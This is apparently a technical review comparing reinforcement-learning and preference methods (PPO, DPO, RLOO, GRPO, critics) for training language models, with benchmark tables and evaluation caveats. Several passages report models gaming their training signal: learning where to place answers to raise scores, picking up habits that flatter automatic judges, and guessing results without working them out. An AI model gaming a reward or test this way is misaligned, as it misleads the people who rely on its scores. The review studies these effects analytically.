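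With 1,000 prompts, chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 points between two methods, so several neighbouring rows are effectively tied. These include the two most useful for judging the critic, REINFORCE with a running average and the policy gradient with a critic, which differ almost only in their baseline. The version without a critic scored 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points higher. None of these leads is convincing alone, but adding a second network of several billion parameters should have visibly improved the scores, and it did not.

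PPO did 20 points worse than the plain policy gradient on Llama dialogue. Clipping rarely took effect, so most of that gap presumably comes from $\lambda$, which lowers the reward when set below 1. Someone who wanted to keep PPO could fix this by setting $\lambda$ to 1.

RLOO with four answers per prompt gained another 6 to 9 points over REINFORCE but required more sampling. Two answers gave nearly all of the benefit. Averaged over the three tests, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons with two answers and 61.9% with four. It beat DPO by 11 points on summaries but by only 5 and 2 points on the two dialogue tests, and the 2-point difference is within the noise.

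The last column of the table is a reason for caution about the PPO row. PPO's dialogue answers averaged 16 tokens, or about a dozen words, which is too short to be very helpful, so the training run probably went wrong. On summaries, where good answers are short anyway, PPO finished a point ahead of DPO.

### PPO with better settings

By early 2024 practice and published benchmarks pointed in different directions. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained ChatGPT and Claude with a reward model and an actor-critic algorithm, the family to which PPO belongs, while DPO and similar methods led many academic tests. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) offered a simple explanation, that the academic PPO runs were badly configured. The team behind it identified three settings that mattered:

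- normalising the advantages across each batch, so that their scale stays steady during training
- using much larger batches
- letting the reference model follow the policy slowly, as a moving average of its weights, instead of freezing it

The third changes the objective as well as the tuning, because the KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it ends up from its starting point. The penalty works in much the same way in DeepSeek's iterative version of GRPO.

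With these settings, PPO beat ordinary DPO on every test the team ran, across dialogue, safety and programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% with ten submissions per problem, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. The abstract's claim that PPO surpasses other methods "in all cases" is slightly overstated. An iterative form of DPO, which collects new pairs from the updated model between rounds, produced safer answers than PPO when both started from the first Llama model. On one programming test with a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

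The three settings mattered a lot for programming but little for Anthropic's dialogues. Cohere's 16-token answers came from the same dialogue data, so the missing settings probably don't explain them. Something else was wrong with that run, and the most plausible cause is $\lambda$.

Ivison and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of the algorithm with that of other training choices. They trained 13-billion-parameter models on 14 preference data sets and scored them on a broad range of benchmarks. With the same starting model and data, PPO did better than DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general areas. Changing the data made a bigger difference. The best preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. The best set was synthetic, with separate ratings for different qualities of an answer. Whether the labels picked the better answer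 in each pair mattered more than how good the answers were.

These are maximum gains on different benchmarks, so their ratio is only a rough guide. Still, a team with limited time would have gained more from improving its labels than from replacing DPO with PPO. A larger reward model helped with mathematics but made little difference elsewhere.

Both results count against the claim that DPO matches PPO, but they are weak evidence that the critic helps. Unlike DPO, PPO uses a critic, a separate reward model and new answers sampled from the current policy during training, and any of the three could account for its lead. RLOO also uses a separate reward model and new answers from the current policy, but it has no critic.

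### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

One way to separate these explanations is to give DPO new answers as it trains. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The model wrote several answers to each of 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. An open-source reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

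The DPO runs differed only in how often the model generating the answers received the latest weights. In the offline run it never received them, so every pair came from the starting model. In the online run it received them after every training step, and in two intermediate runs after every 5 or 10 steps. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained with GRPO, updating at every step. Their version subtracts the group average but omits both divisions that Liu and colleagues had criticised.

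| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard score, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, answers from the starting model only | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new weights every step | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, new weights every step | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Generating new answers during training, instead of using a fixed data set, improved DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. The loss function made less difference. With equally fresh answers, DPO scored 8 points higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval and 4 points lower on Arena-Hard. The offline run's pairs came from the same model that was then trained on them, but they went out of date during training. As the policy improves, its typical mistakes change, so training on a fixed data set keeps correcting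 the old ones.

It is less clear how fresh the answers must be. A delay of 10 steps lowered the Arena-Hard score by about 7 points and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged, while a delay of 5 steps lowered AlpacaEval by 4 points and left Arena-Hard almost unchanged. Some delay is convenient because a separate group of processors can then generate answers in bulk without waiting for each update.

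This helps explain the earlier disagreements. Nearly every comparison of PPO with DPO had also compared fresh answers with fixed ones, and the fresh answers gave PPO an advantage that had little to do with its machinery. The strong safety result for iterative DPO fits this pattern, but iterative DPO generally trailed PPO on the other tests in that comparison, so fresh answers may not explain the whole difference. The theory described earlier also predicts that online sampling helps.

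But online DPO needs labels for new answers, and people can't label thousands of pairs between training steps. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore used a reward model, which DPO was designed to do without. With the reward model in memory, online DPO takes 140 GB in the 7-billion-parameter example, the same as GRPO. Moving online therefore gives up most of DPO's practical advantage over critic-free reinforcement learning. Its remaining advantage is that its loss works on stored answers as well as new ones. DPO on fixed pairs still needs the fewest resources, and it nearly doubled the starting model's win rate on AlpacaEval.

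### Who tuned the baseline

In each of the first three comparisons, the winner was the method that the researchers were proposing or defending: DPO for Rafailov and colleagues, RLOO for Ahmadian and colleagues, and PPO for the team that set out to rehabilitate it. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know how their own method fails and keep adjusting it until it works, but tend to stop tuning a rival once it reaches a plausible score. Ivison's and Lanchantin's teams, which had less stake in any one algorithm, found smaller differences between algorithms than between data sources.

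It is hard to tune competing methods fairly. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT but only two for PPO. This made no difference, because they used the lowest rate, $10^{-6}$, for every method. But that was the bottom of the range, so we don't know whether PPO would have done better with a lower one. They also reported each method at the checkpoint with the highest reward on test prompts, which inflates every method's results somewhat, and those of noisy methods most.

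The weak PPO baselines are also a good argument for simpler methods. If capable researchers at Stanford and Cohere could not get PPO to work well, then it is hard to use, and most teams that adopt it will get similar results. But a company with a dedicated reinforcement-learning group may care more about the best result PPO can reach than about what a typical team will get, and the 2023 experiments provide little evidence about that best result.

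### Who judged the answers

Only Rafailov and colleagues checked their main comparison of PPO and DPO with a small, dedicated panel of human readers. Ahmadian and colleagues relied on GPT-4 throughout and listed the lack of a human check as a limitation. GPT-4 of that period made some basic mistakes. In one example from the DPO tests, someone asks for 7 plus 2. GPT-4 judged the comparison answer, 11, to be the accurate one, although the DPO model had correctly answered 9 before rambling about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method".

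A single error like this averages out, but a steady preference for long answers does not. Among the seven methods in the Cohere experiments that sampled during training, ranking by win rate on Llama dialogue gives almost the same order as ranking by answer length, with only the top two swapped. Better training may have taught the models to give fuller, more helpful answers, or GPT-4 may simply have rewarded length. DPO's answers were by far the longest, at 104 tokens, but won slightly less often than RLOO's, so length can't fully explain the results. Still, without a correction for length, the size of PPO's deficit on dialogue is unreliable.

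Later tests control better for length. The AlpacaEval figures at Meta include a statistical adjustment for it, and Lanchantin and colleagues chose their checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. But AlpacaEval compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, so a win rate of 83% would make an 8-billion-parameter model far better than GPT-4 Turbo at ordinary requests, which is hard to believe. Training against a reward model probably teaches a model some habits that raise its scores from automatic judges in general. Online methods optimize more strongly against the reward model than offline DPO does, so part of their 30-point lead may come from these habits. The 12-point lead on Arena-Hard, which uses a different judge, is a safer guide to the size of the effect, though it has the same problem.

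### What holds up

The finding about the critic has held up best. The comparison behind it changed almost nothing except the critic and gave the same result on two data sets and two base models. The finding also agrees with the argument that a critic has little to add when a finished answer receives a single score. PPO's later wins don't contradict it, because they were over DPO. The finding applies to single replies of modest length, which is what all these experiments tested.

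The original claim for DPO needs more qualification. On fixed pairs, DPO came close to PPO in summarisation and in Ivison's general benchmarks while using half the memory, but it no longer looks like an equal substitute for methods that train on the model's own current answers. Changing the DPO loss doesn't seem to help. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested 20 variants of it on school mathematics, in 100 runs, and none was significantly better than the original.

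Model size is a weakness in all of this evidence. Apart from the programming tests, no model had more than 13 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Li also found that the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters became the best at 7 billion on the same mathematics problems, so a ranking of methods on small models may not hold at commercial scale. The most informative experiment missing from these studies would compare a carefully tuned PPO, with $\lambda$ at 1 and the three recommended settings, against RLOO on the same preference data with people as judges. It would cost less than testing at commercial scale.

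## Controlled comparisons on mathematics problems with checkable answers

When a mathematics problem has a single numerical answer, a short program can compare the model's final answer with the known one and return 1 or 0. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. It removes two of the doubts about the preference experiments. The reward is no longer an estimate fitted to people's labels, and the same program can score the trained models, so a judge's preference for long answers can't affect the result.

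Scores on mathematics problems can be misleading. The grading program looks for the answer in a set place, often a box that the prompt asks for, so a model can raise its score just by learning where to put the answer. Many test problems are on the web with their solutions and may have been in a model's pretraining data. Some popular tests are also small. AIME 2025, an American school competition, has 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

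### DeepSeekMath in 2024

Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, using about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and to MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that the training questions did not cover.

These figures compare the model with its starting point, so they show that training without a critic works, but not whether a matched PPO run would have done better. The rewards also came from a reward model trained on checked answers, so the experiment only partly tested verifiable rewards.

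In the paper's matched tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, training on fresh correct answers overtook training on a fixed set, and GRPO beat both. GRPO did better still when the reward model scored each step of a solution.

Shao and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question before and after training the 7-billion-parameter model. After training, the most common answer was right more often, but the share of questions with at least one right answer did not rise. GRPO had made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

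### Seven methods on two base models

Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods on Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The training problems ranged from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration, the model answered 1,024 of them, four times each for RAFT and GRPO. Each correct answer received +1 and each incorrect one −1. The scores below are average accuracies over 16 attempts per problem on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

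| Method | Answers it trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | pairs | 48.8 | not tested |
| RAFT | correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | all | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | all | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | correct only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | all | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | groups with both right and wrong answers | 56.4 | 28.5 |

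Plain RAFT, the simplest method in the table, achieved 88% of GRPO's gain over the starting model on Qwen and 84% on Llama. RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping, scored within a point of GRPO on both models.

PPO, the only method with a critic, finished 3.8 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 1.5 points behind on Llama. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, but the settings they list (batch size, minibatch size and the policy's learning rate) include nothing specific to the critic, so PPO might have scored higher if the critic had been tuned too. A second comparison found almost no difference between PPO and GRPO. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained the same Qwen model on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. PPO reached 76.6% on the MATH test and GRPO 76.3%. On AIME 2025, GRPO led by 10.3% to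 8.5%, a difference of about half a problem. Neither study gives evidence that a critic helps on such problems.

Xiong and colleagues report one figure per method, without the spread between repeated runs, which can be large. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained GRPO three times on each of three sets of problems, changing only the random seed, and the standard deviation of test accuracy was between 0.5 and 3.9 points. Given that much variation, the last three rows of the table are tied, and GRPO's lead over PPO is at most weak evidence that it performs better.

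### Why GRPO beat plain REINFORCE

GRPO scored 2.4 points higher than REINFORCE on Qwen and 4.2 points higher on Llama. When every answer in a group is wrong, plain REINFORCE lowers the probability of all of them, while GRPO gets no learning signal from the group.

To find out whether this mattered, Xiong and colleagues changed REINFORCE one step at a time on the Llama model. Removing prompts whose answers were all wrong gave by far the largest improvement. Removing prompts whose answers were all right did little, as did dividing by the standard deviation. They concluded that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mostly because of the prompts it ignores. Their minimal version, Reinforce-Rej, removes both kinds of prompts and leaves the rewards unchanged.

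One variant that Xiong and colleagues tested fits this account badly. It subtracts each group's average reward, which also gives all-wrong groups an advantage of zero, so it should have captured most of the benefit. Instead, the model drifted further from its starting point and its reward was no higher, which they interpreted as a sign of instability. The ablation also used only one 3-billion-parameter model and measured reward on the training problems. It is therefore better evidence that all-wrong groups harm plain REINFORCE than that ignoring them explains GRPO's performance.

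Some evidence supports the finding that the division matters little. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared several ways of weighting easy and hard problems, again on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on MATH started at 38%, and every variant finished between 53% and 56%.

### When clipping matters

Ahmadian and colleagues had turned clipping off without harm. But when Xiong and colleagues added the probability ratio to RAFT without clipping, the model's reward was lower than with plain RAFT.

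Clipping can be important even when it rarely takes effect. In the Cohere experiments, it affected the loss less than 5% of the time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the usual rate in GRPO training is below 1%. Yet when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with random rewards and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply at around step 150, when the gradients exploded. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not collapse when trained without clipping.

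Both findings can be true because clipping guards against large updates, which are rare. Their likelihood depends on the model, how far the policy moves between samples, and the length of the answers. Cohere's dialogue answers averaged between 16 and 104 tokens, while Xiong and colleagues allowed up to 4,096, which gives many more places where a ratio can become extreme.

Training only on correct answers also makes an unclipped ratio more dangerous. The gradient for each token is proportional to its ratio. If a token in a correct answer has become three times as likely since the model sampled it, its weight is 3, so the next step increases its probability even more strongly. For a token in a wrong answer, the weight shrinks as the probability falls. Plain RAFT gives every token a weight of 1, which may be why an unclipped ratio did worse than no ratio.

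However, clipping holds back unlikely tokens the most. With the usual threshold of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the training objective stops rewarding further increases, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. For RAFT++ on Llama, Xiong and colleagues raised the upper threshold to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. The model's answers stayed more varied, and it did better late in training, the stage where training on correct answers alone had previously stalled.

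### Learning from wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues trained one model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong answers, which the training made less likely. They then measured how often each model solved a problem at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
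| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

A model trained without any correct answers did about as well on the first attempt as one trained with GRPO. A model trained only on correct answers scored just two points below the GRPO model on the first attempt, but after 256 attempts it still failed on 8.8% of the problems, compared with 3.1% before training.

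This happens because updates from wrong and right answers affect the alternative tokens differently. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and samples the first. If the answer is wrong, one large update lowers the first token to 0.32 and raises the others to 0.43 and 0.26, so probability moves to tokens that already had substantial probability. If the answer is right, an update of the same size raises the first token to 0.68 and lowers the others to 0.18 and 0.14, even if they would have led to a correct solution too. Updates from wrong answers also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

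This works only if the model's second choice is good. Zhu and colleagues tested two Qwen models and found that training on wrong answers alone made performance decline after several hundred steps. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on three models and found that training on either kind of answer alone did worse than training on both. With only correct answers, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess the result without working it out. With only wrong answers, it eventually produced garbled text, because repeatedly lowering the probability of likely tokens had raised the probability of irrelevant ones. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best results came from giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues had used a tenth, so both studies favor giving correct answers less weight but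 differ on how much less.

### Fresh answers or wrong answers

Chaudhry's experiment produced a much larger gap between GRPO and training on correct answers. A program generated problems that start from a range of integers, filter and transform it, and ask for a count or a sum. Each method trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same sets of up to 100 problems. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the starting model generated a single batch of 192 answers to each problem. Chaudhry registered the main predictions in advance and gave RFT 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used an existing recipe unchanged.

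GRPO scored between 8 and 11 points higher than RFT on all three sets of problems. On the mixed-difficulty set, GRPO solved 78.8%, compared with 69.6% for RFT and 67.3% for the starting model. Most of the gain over the starting model came from hard problems, where the share solved rose from 29% to 58%.

Chaudhry also tested whether RFT could catch up by training only on problems with both right and wrong answers, which are the ones that give GRPO a signal. It could not, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set. This result is consistent with the ablation on Llama, because RFT never trains on wrong answers and so has no harmful groups to remove. The filter mainly removed hard problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, most of which had at least one correct solution among the 192.

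Repeating RFT for three rounds, with new answers each time, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between RFT and GRPO on the filtered problems. GRPO sampled new answers 300 times. Xiong and colleagues sampled new answers at every iteration of their RAFT runs and found a gap of 4 points or less. Stale answers probably explain a good part of Chaudhry's gap, as they did for DPO on preference data, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to say how much.

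### Gains from random rewards

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, and a 2025 result cast doubt on what can be learned from experiments on them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao (not the DeepSeekMath author), Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded its answers at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model family.

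A random reward is unrelated to the answer, so the average policy gradient is zero. Shao and Li's team argued that clipping makes it nonzero by favouring tokens that are already likely, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems published after the model's release, the figure was zero. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards made it worse. The result was similar in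 a single run on another Qwen model using Chaudhry's generated problems, where random rewards lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%.

Chen and colleagues reject both explanations. Turning clipping off often improved their random-reward runs, and a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also gained, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. They think strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already right. But they note that their Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of exposure to MATH-500, so their test doesn't rule out memorization. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) again found that rewards for incorrect answers improved a Qwen model but not Llama or OLMo. When *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens, the effect of random rewards on OLMo 2 depended sharply on whether the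 prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable rewards, treats the cause as an open question.

Some of the apparent gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, a fixed layout for conversations, makes Qwen's base models do much worse, so training that only teaches the format looks like progress in mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning measured their base models badly, and that a trained model should at least beat the same base model with a better prompt. In the two studies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B above, Xiong and colleagues gave the model's starting accuracy on MATH-500 as 41.3%, while Zhu and colleagues measured 63.2% on the MATH test with less random sampling. That difference is as large as the gain from random rewards.

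A low starting score makes ties between methods less informative, though it affects every method in a matched comparison equally and so doesn't by itself favour GRPO or RAFT. If random rewards can produce 74% of the gain from correct ones, most of the improvement on this model and test requires no information about which answers are right, and methods will finish close together whether they use that information well or badly. The near-tie between RAFT++ and GRPO is more convincing because it also appeared on Llama, as did the faster loss of variety when training used only correct answers. The experiments with wrong answers alone lack support from a second model family, since all four models that Zhu's and Tang's teams trained were Qwen models or derived from one.

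### How much short problems can test

Given 64 attempts at each problem, Chaudhry's starting model solved 98% of the first 100 test problems, and the model trained with GRPO solved about 96%. As in DeepSeekMath, training had turned occasional successes into reliable ones. Experiments of this kind can therefore rank methods by how efficiently they make success reliable, using exact rewards, several repeated runs and little compute.

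Controlled comparisons can't rank methods on problems that the model almost never solves. At a success rate of one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight sampled answers contain a correct one, so GRPO, RLOO and rejection sampling all get almost no training signal.

Short answers also make it easier to do without a critic, because giving every token the same credit does little harm when a solution has few irrelevant steps. Researchers have since tested critics on longer tasks. The limit on answer length can distort a comparison even on short tasks. GRPO made Chaudhry's models write longer answers, and on problems harder than those in training, between 20% and 55% of their answers hit the limit of 4,352 tokens and were counted as wrong. GRPO still scored higher than RFT on those problems, but Chaudhry drew no conclusion from the scores because so many answers were unfinished.

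## Experiments that put the critic and other parts back

The comparisons that favoured simple methods used answers of a few dozen to a few thousand tokens. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands, and an agent that runs programs may take dozens of turns before a test shows whether it succeeded. On longer tasks, some researchers have put the critic back. Others kept GRPO but had to add parts to stop training from stalling or collapsing.

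### Why PPO failed on long answers

Ordinary PPO does badly on long mathematical reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition problems, with up to 8,000 tokens per answer. Under PPO, the answers soon got shorter and accuracy on AIME fell to 5.6%, while GRPO reached 35.8%. The checker gave no extra reward for short answers, so the team looked for the cause in the advantage estimates.

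They found two causes. The first was the usual practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give lower scores to less complete ones. When it is used as a critic, its predicted score therefore rises as more of the answer is written, regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and PPO treats each rise as a gain. Early tokens get the most undeserved credit because most of the rise comes after them, and this bias pushed the policy towards short answers.

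The second cause was the setting $\lambda=0.95$, which comes from robotics and games. It shrinks the weight of the final reward by 5% for each token between the reward and the token receiving credit. Only 0.6% of the weight is left at a distance of 100 tokens and effectively none at 1,000, so the critic was learning almost entirely from its own predictions.

VC-PPO, the repaired version, first freezes the policy and trains the critic on the actual outcomes of the policy's answers. It then uses $\lambda=1$ for the critic's training targets and a slightly lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. Accuracy rose to 41.9%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%, though the two scored within a point of each other on science questions and programming contests.

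When the policy also used $\lambda=1$, accuracy was only 29.4%. Ahmadian and colleagues had found $\lambda=1$ best on short replies. Gradients from long answers are noisier, so accepting a little bias to reduce the noise can be worthwhile if the critic is accurate.

In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added five more changes. One sets $\lambda$ to $1-1/(0.05\,l)$, where $l$ is the answer's length in tokens, so $\lambda$ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The team then removed each of the seven changes in turn.

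| Version, all on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| without separate $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 |
| without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| without a higher upper clipping threshold | 46 |
| without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| without an imitation term on correct answers | 54 |
| without several answers per prompt | 55 |
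| DAPO, an improved GRPO | 50 |

The three changes to the critic and its use mattered most. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. But the critic may not account for all of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO, because DAPO has no imitation term and VAPO scored 54 without one.

### What a critic learns within one answer

The argument for using a critic on long answers is that it can distinguish good steps from bad ones. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They stopped a model's answers at intermediate points, sampled many continuations from each, and took the share that ended correctly as the true value of that point. The true value often rose or fell sharply from one step to the next. In what they call value flattening, the critic's prediction barely moved, and sometimes it moved in the wrong direction.

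One cause lies in the critic's loss. With $\lambda=1$, the setting that rescued VC-PPO, the critic's target at every token is the final reward $R$. For an answer of $T$ tokens with forecasts $v_t$ and average forecast $\bar v$, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second part of the loss penalises any change of forecast within the answer. Suppose the reward is 1 and the critic forecasts 0.2 before a decisive step and 0.8 after it. The loss is $0.25+0.09=0.34$, whereas a constant forecast of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25. In a finite run, the penalty therefore favours flat forecasts. With unlimited data and a flexible enough critic it would do no harm, because the forecast with the lowest average error at each point is still the true value.

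The other cause is that neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so they push the critic in nearly the same direction, and thousands of updates carry much less information than the same number of independent ones would. The team's remedy, SP³O, trains the critic on only three widely spaced positions per answer. It reduced the critic's forecast error by 36% when measured 30% of the way through an answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. Policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters also improved.

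A critic whose forecasts stay flat through an answer uses extra compute to provide what GRPO gets from a group average. In *Unlocking the Critic*, which used a frozen critic as the reward, Li and colleagues tested their critic on pairs of answers, one that would succeed and one that would fail. After only 256 tokens of each, the critic ranked the pair correctly about 96% of the time, mostly by distinguishing hard problems from easier ones. When both answers were attempts at the same problem, its accuracy started near chance and reached 84% only after 4,096 tokens.

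A larger critic doesn't seem to help. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed 8-billion-parameter model, using ten random seeds per size. Critics of all sizes had similar errors, and the results at every size varied sharply with the seed. The team suggests that the task needs more sequential computation than one pass through a network allows. Complexity theory offers some support, because a fixed-depth network is widely believed to be unable to compute the values of certain decision problems in one pass. But those problems are constructed worst cases, and the mathematics problems used in training may not resemble them.

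Their alternative is GenAC, a critic that reasons in writing about a partial solution before scoring it from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to finish the same partial solution correctly. GPT-5, which wrote the critic's first training examples, made poor predictions without such information. GenAC learned from fewer samples than methods without a critic and kept improving after they had levelled off. It is the most elaborate critic described here, because it has to generate text for every segment of every answer it judges.

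Li and colleagues attribute the instability of critic-based training to the policy updates. PPO trained steadily for hundreds of steps with one update per batch, but with 2 to 16 updates, the randomness of the model's answers either collapsed or kept rising. The steady training doesn't rule out value flattening, because training can be stable even when the critic's forecasts within an answer are poor.

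### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, but which method performs better can depend on the batch size. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of answers per update across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. Both methods used the same loss and differed only in how they estimated advantages. The tasks were two simulated control problems, mathematics with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and terminal work, in which an agent types commands for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

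They also varied how much PPO relied on its critic, using VAPO's formula $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha l)$, where $l$ is the answer's length. A smaller $\alpha$ makes PPO rely more on the critic and less on the actual reward. At the first token of a long answer, the actual reward has a weight of about 0.00005 when $\alpha=0.1$, 0.14 when $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 when $\alpha=1.5$.

| Task and answers per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
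|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
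| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO generally does better than GRPO when the batch is small. In mathematics, GRPO matches the PPO setting that relies least on the critic at a batch size of 256 answers. At 1,024, it matches the middle setting and overtakes the one that relies most on the critic. On the terminal tasks, GRPO catches up only at 2,048. The next smaller batch tested was 512, so it could have caught up anywhere between 512 and 2,048.

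Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction of the gradient. They set its size aside because optimizers such as Adam largely rescale it anyway. Each method has an alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one, and a noise scale $\nu$, the variance of its estimates divided by the squared length of their average. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine with the true gradient is roughly

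$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the expected cosine above $c$. Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$, because its imperfect critic reduces noise but adds bias, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=2{,}000$. With 100 answers, the expected cosine is 0.33 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. The two methods are equal at about 2,170 answers. Relying less on the critic raises PPO's $c$, which moves this crossover to larger batches or removes it.

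Longer tasks are noisier because a single reward at the end must account for more actions. In one control problem with a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. PPO's alignment there was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. The team made these measurements only on the control problems. In language models, optimizers and slightly outdated samples weaken the link between gradient direction and progress, so the theory is a less certain explanation of the language results.

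PPO with $\lambda=1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, did almost exactly as well on the control problems as PPO with $\alpha=1.5$. A good baseline can therefore provide most of a critic's benefit on those problems, without replacing the reward with forecasts. VAPO relied far more on its critic's forecasts, since its $\alpha$ of 0.05 gives the final reward a weight of about two billionths at the first token. Either its critic was fairly accurate, or its results could have been even better if it had relied on the critic less.

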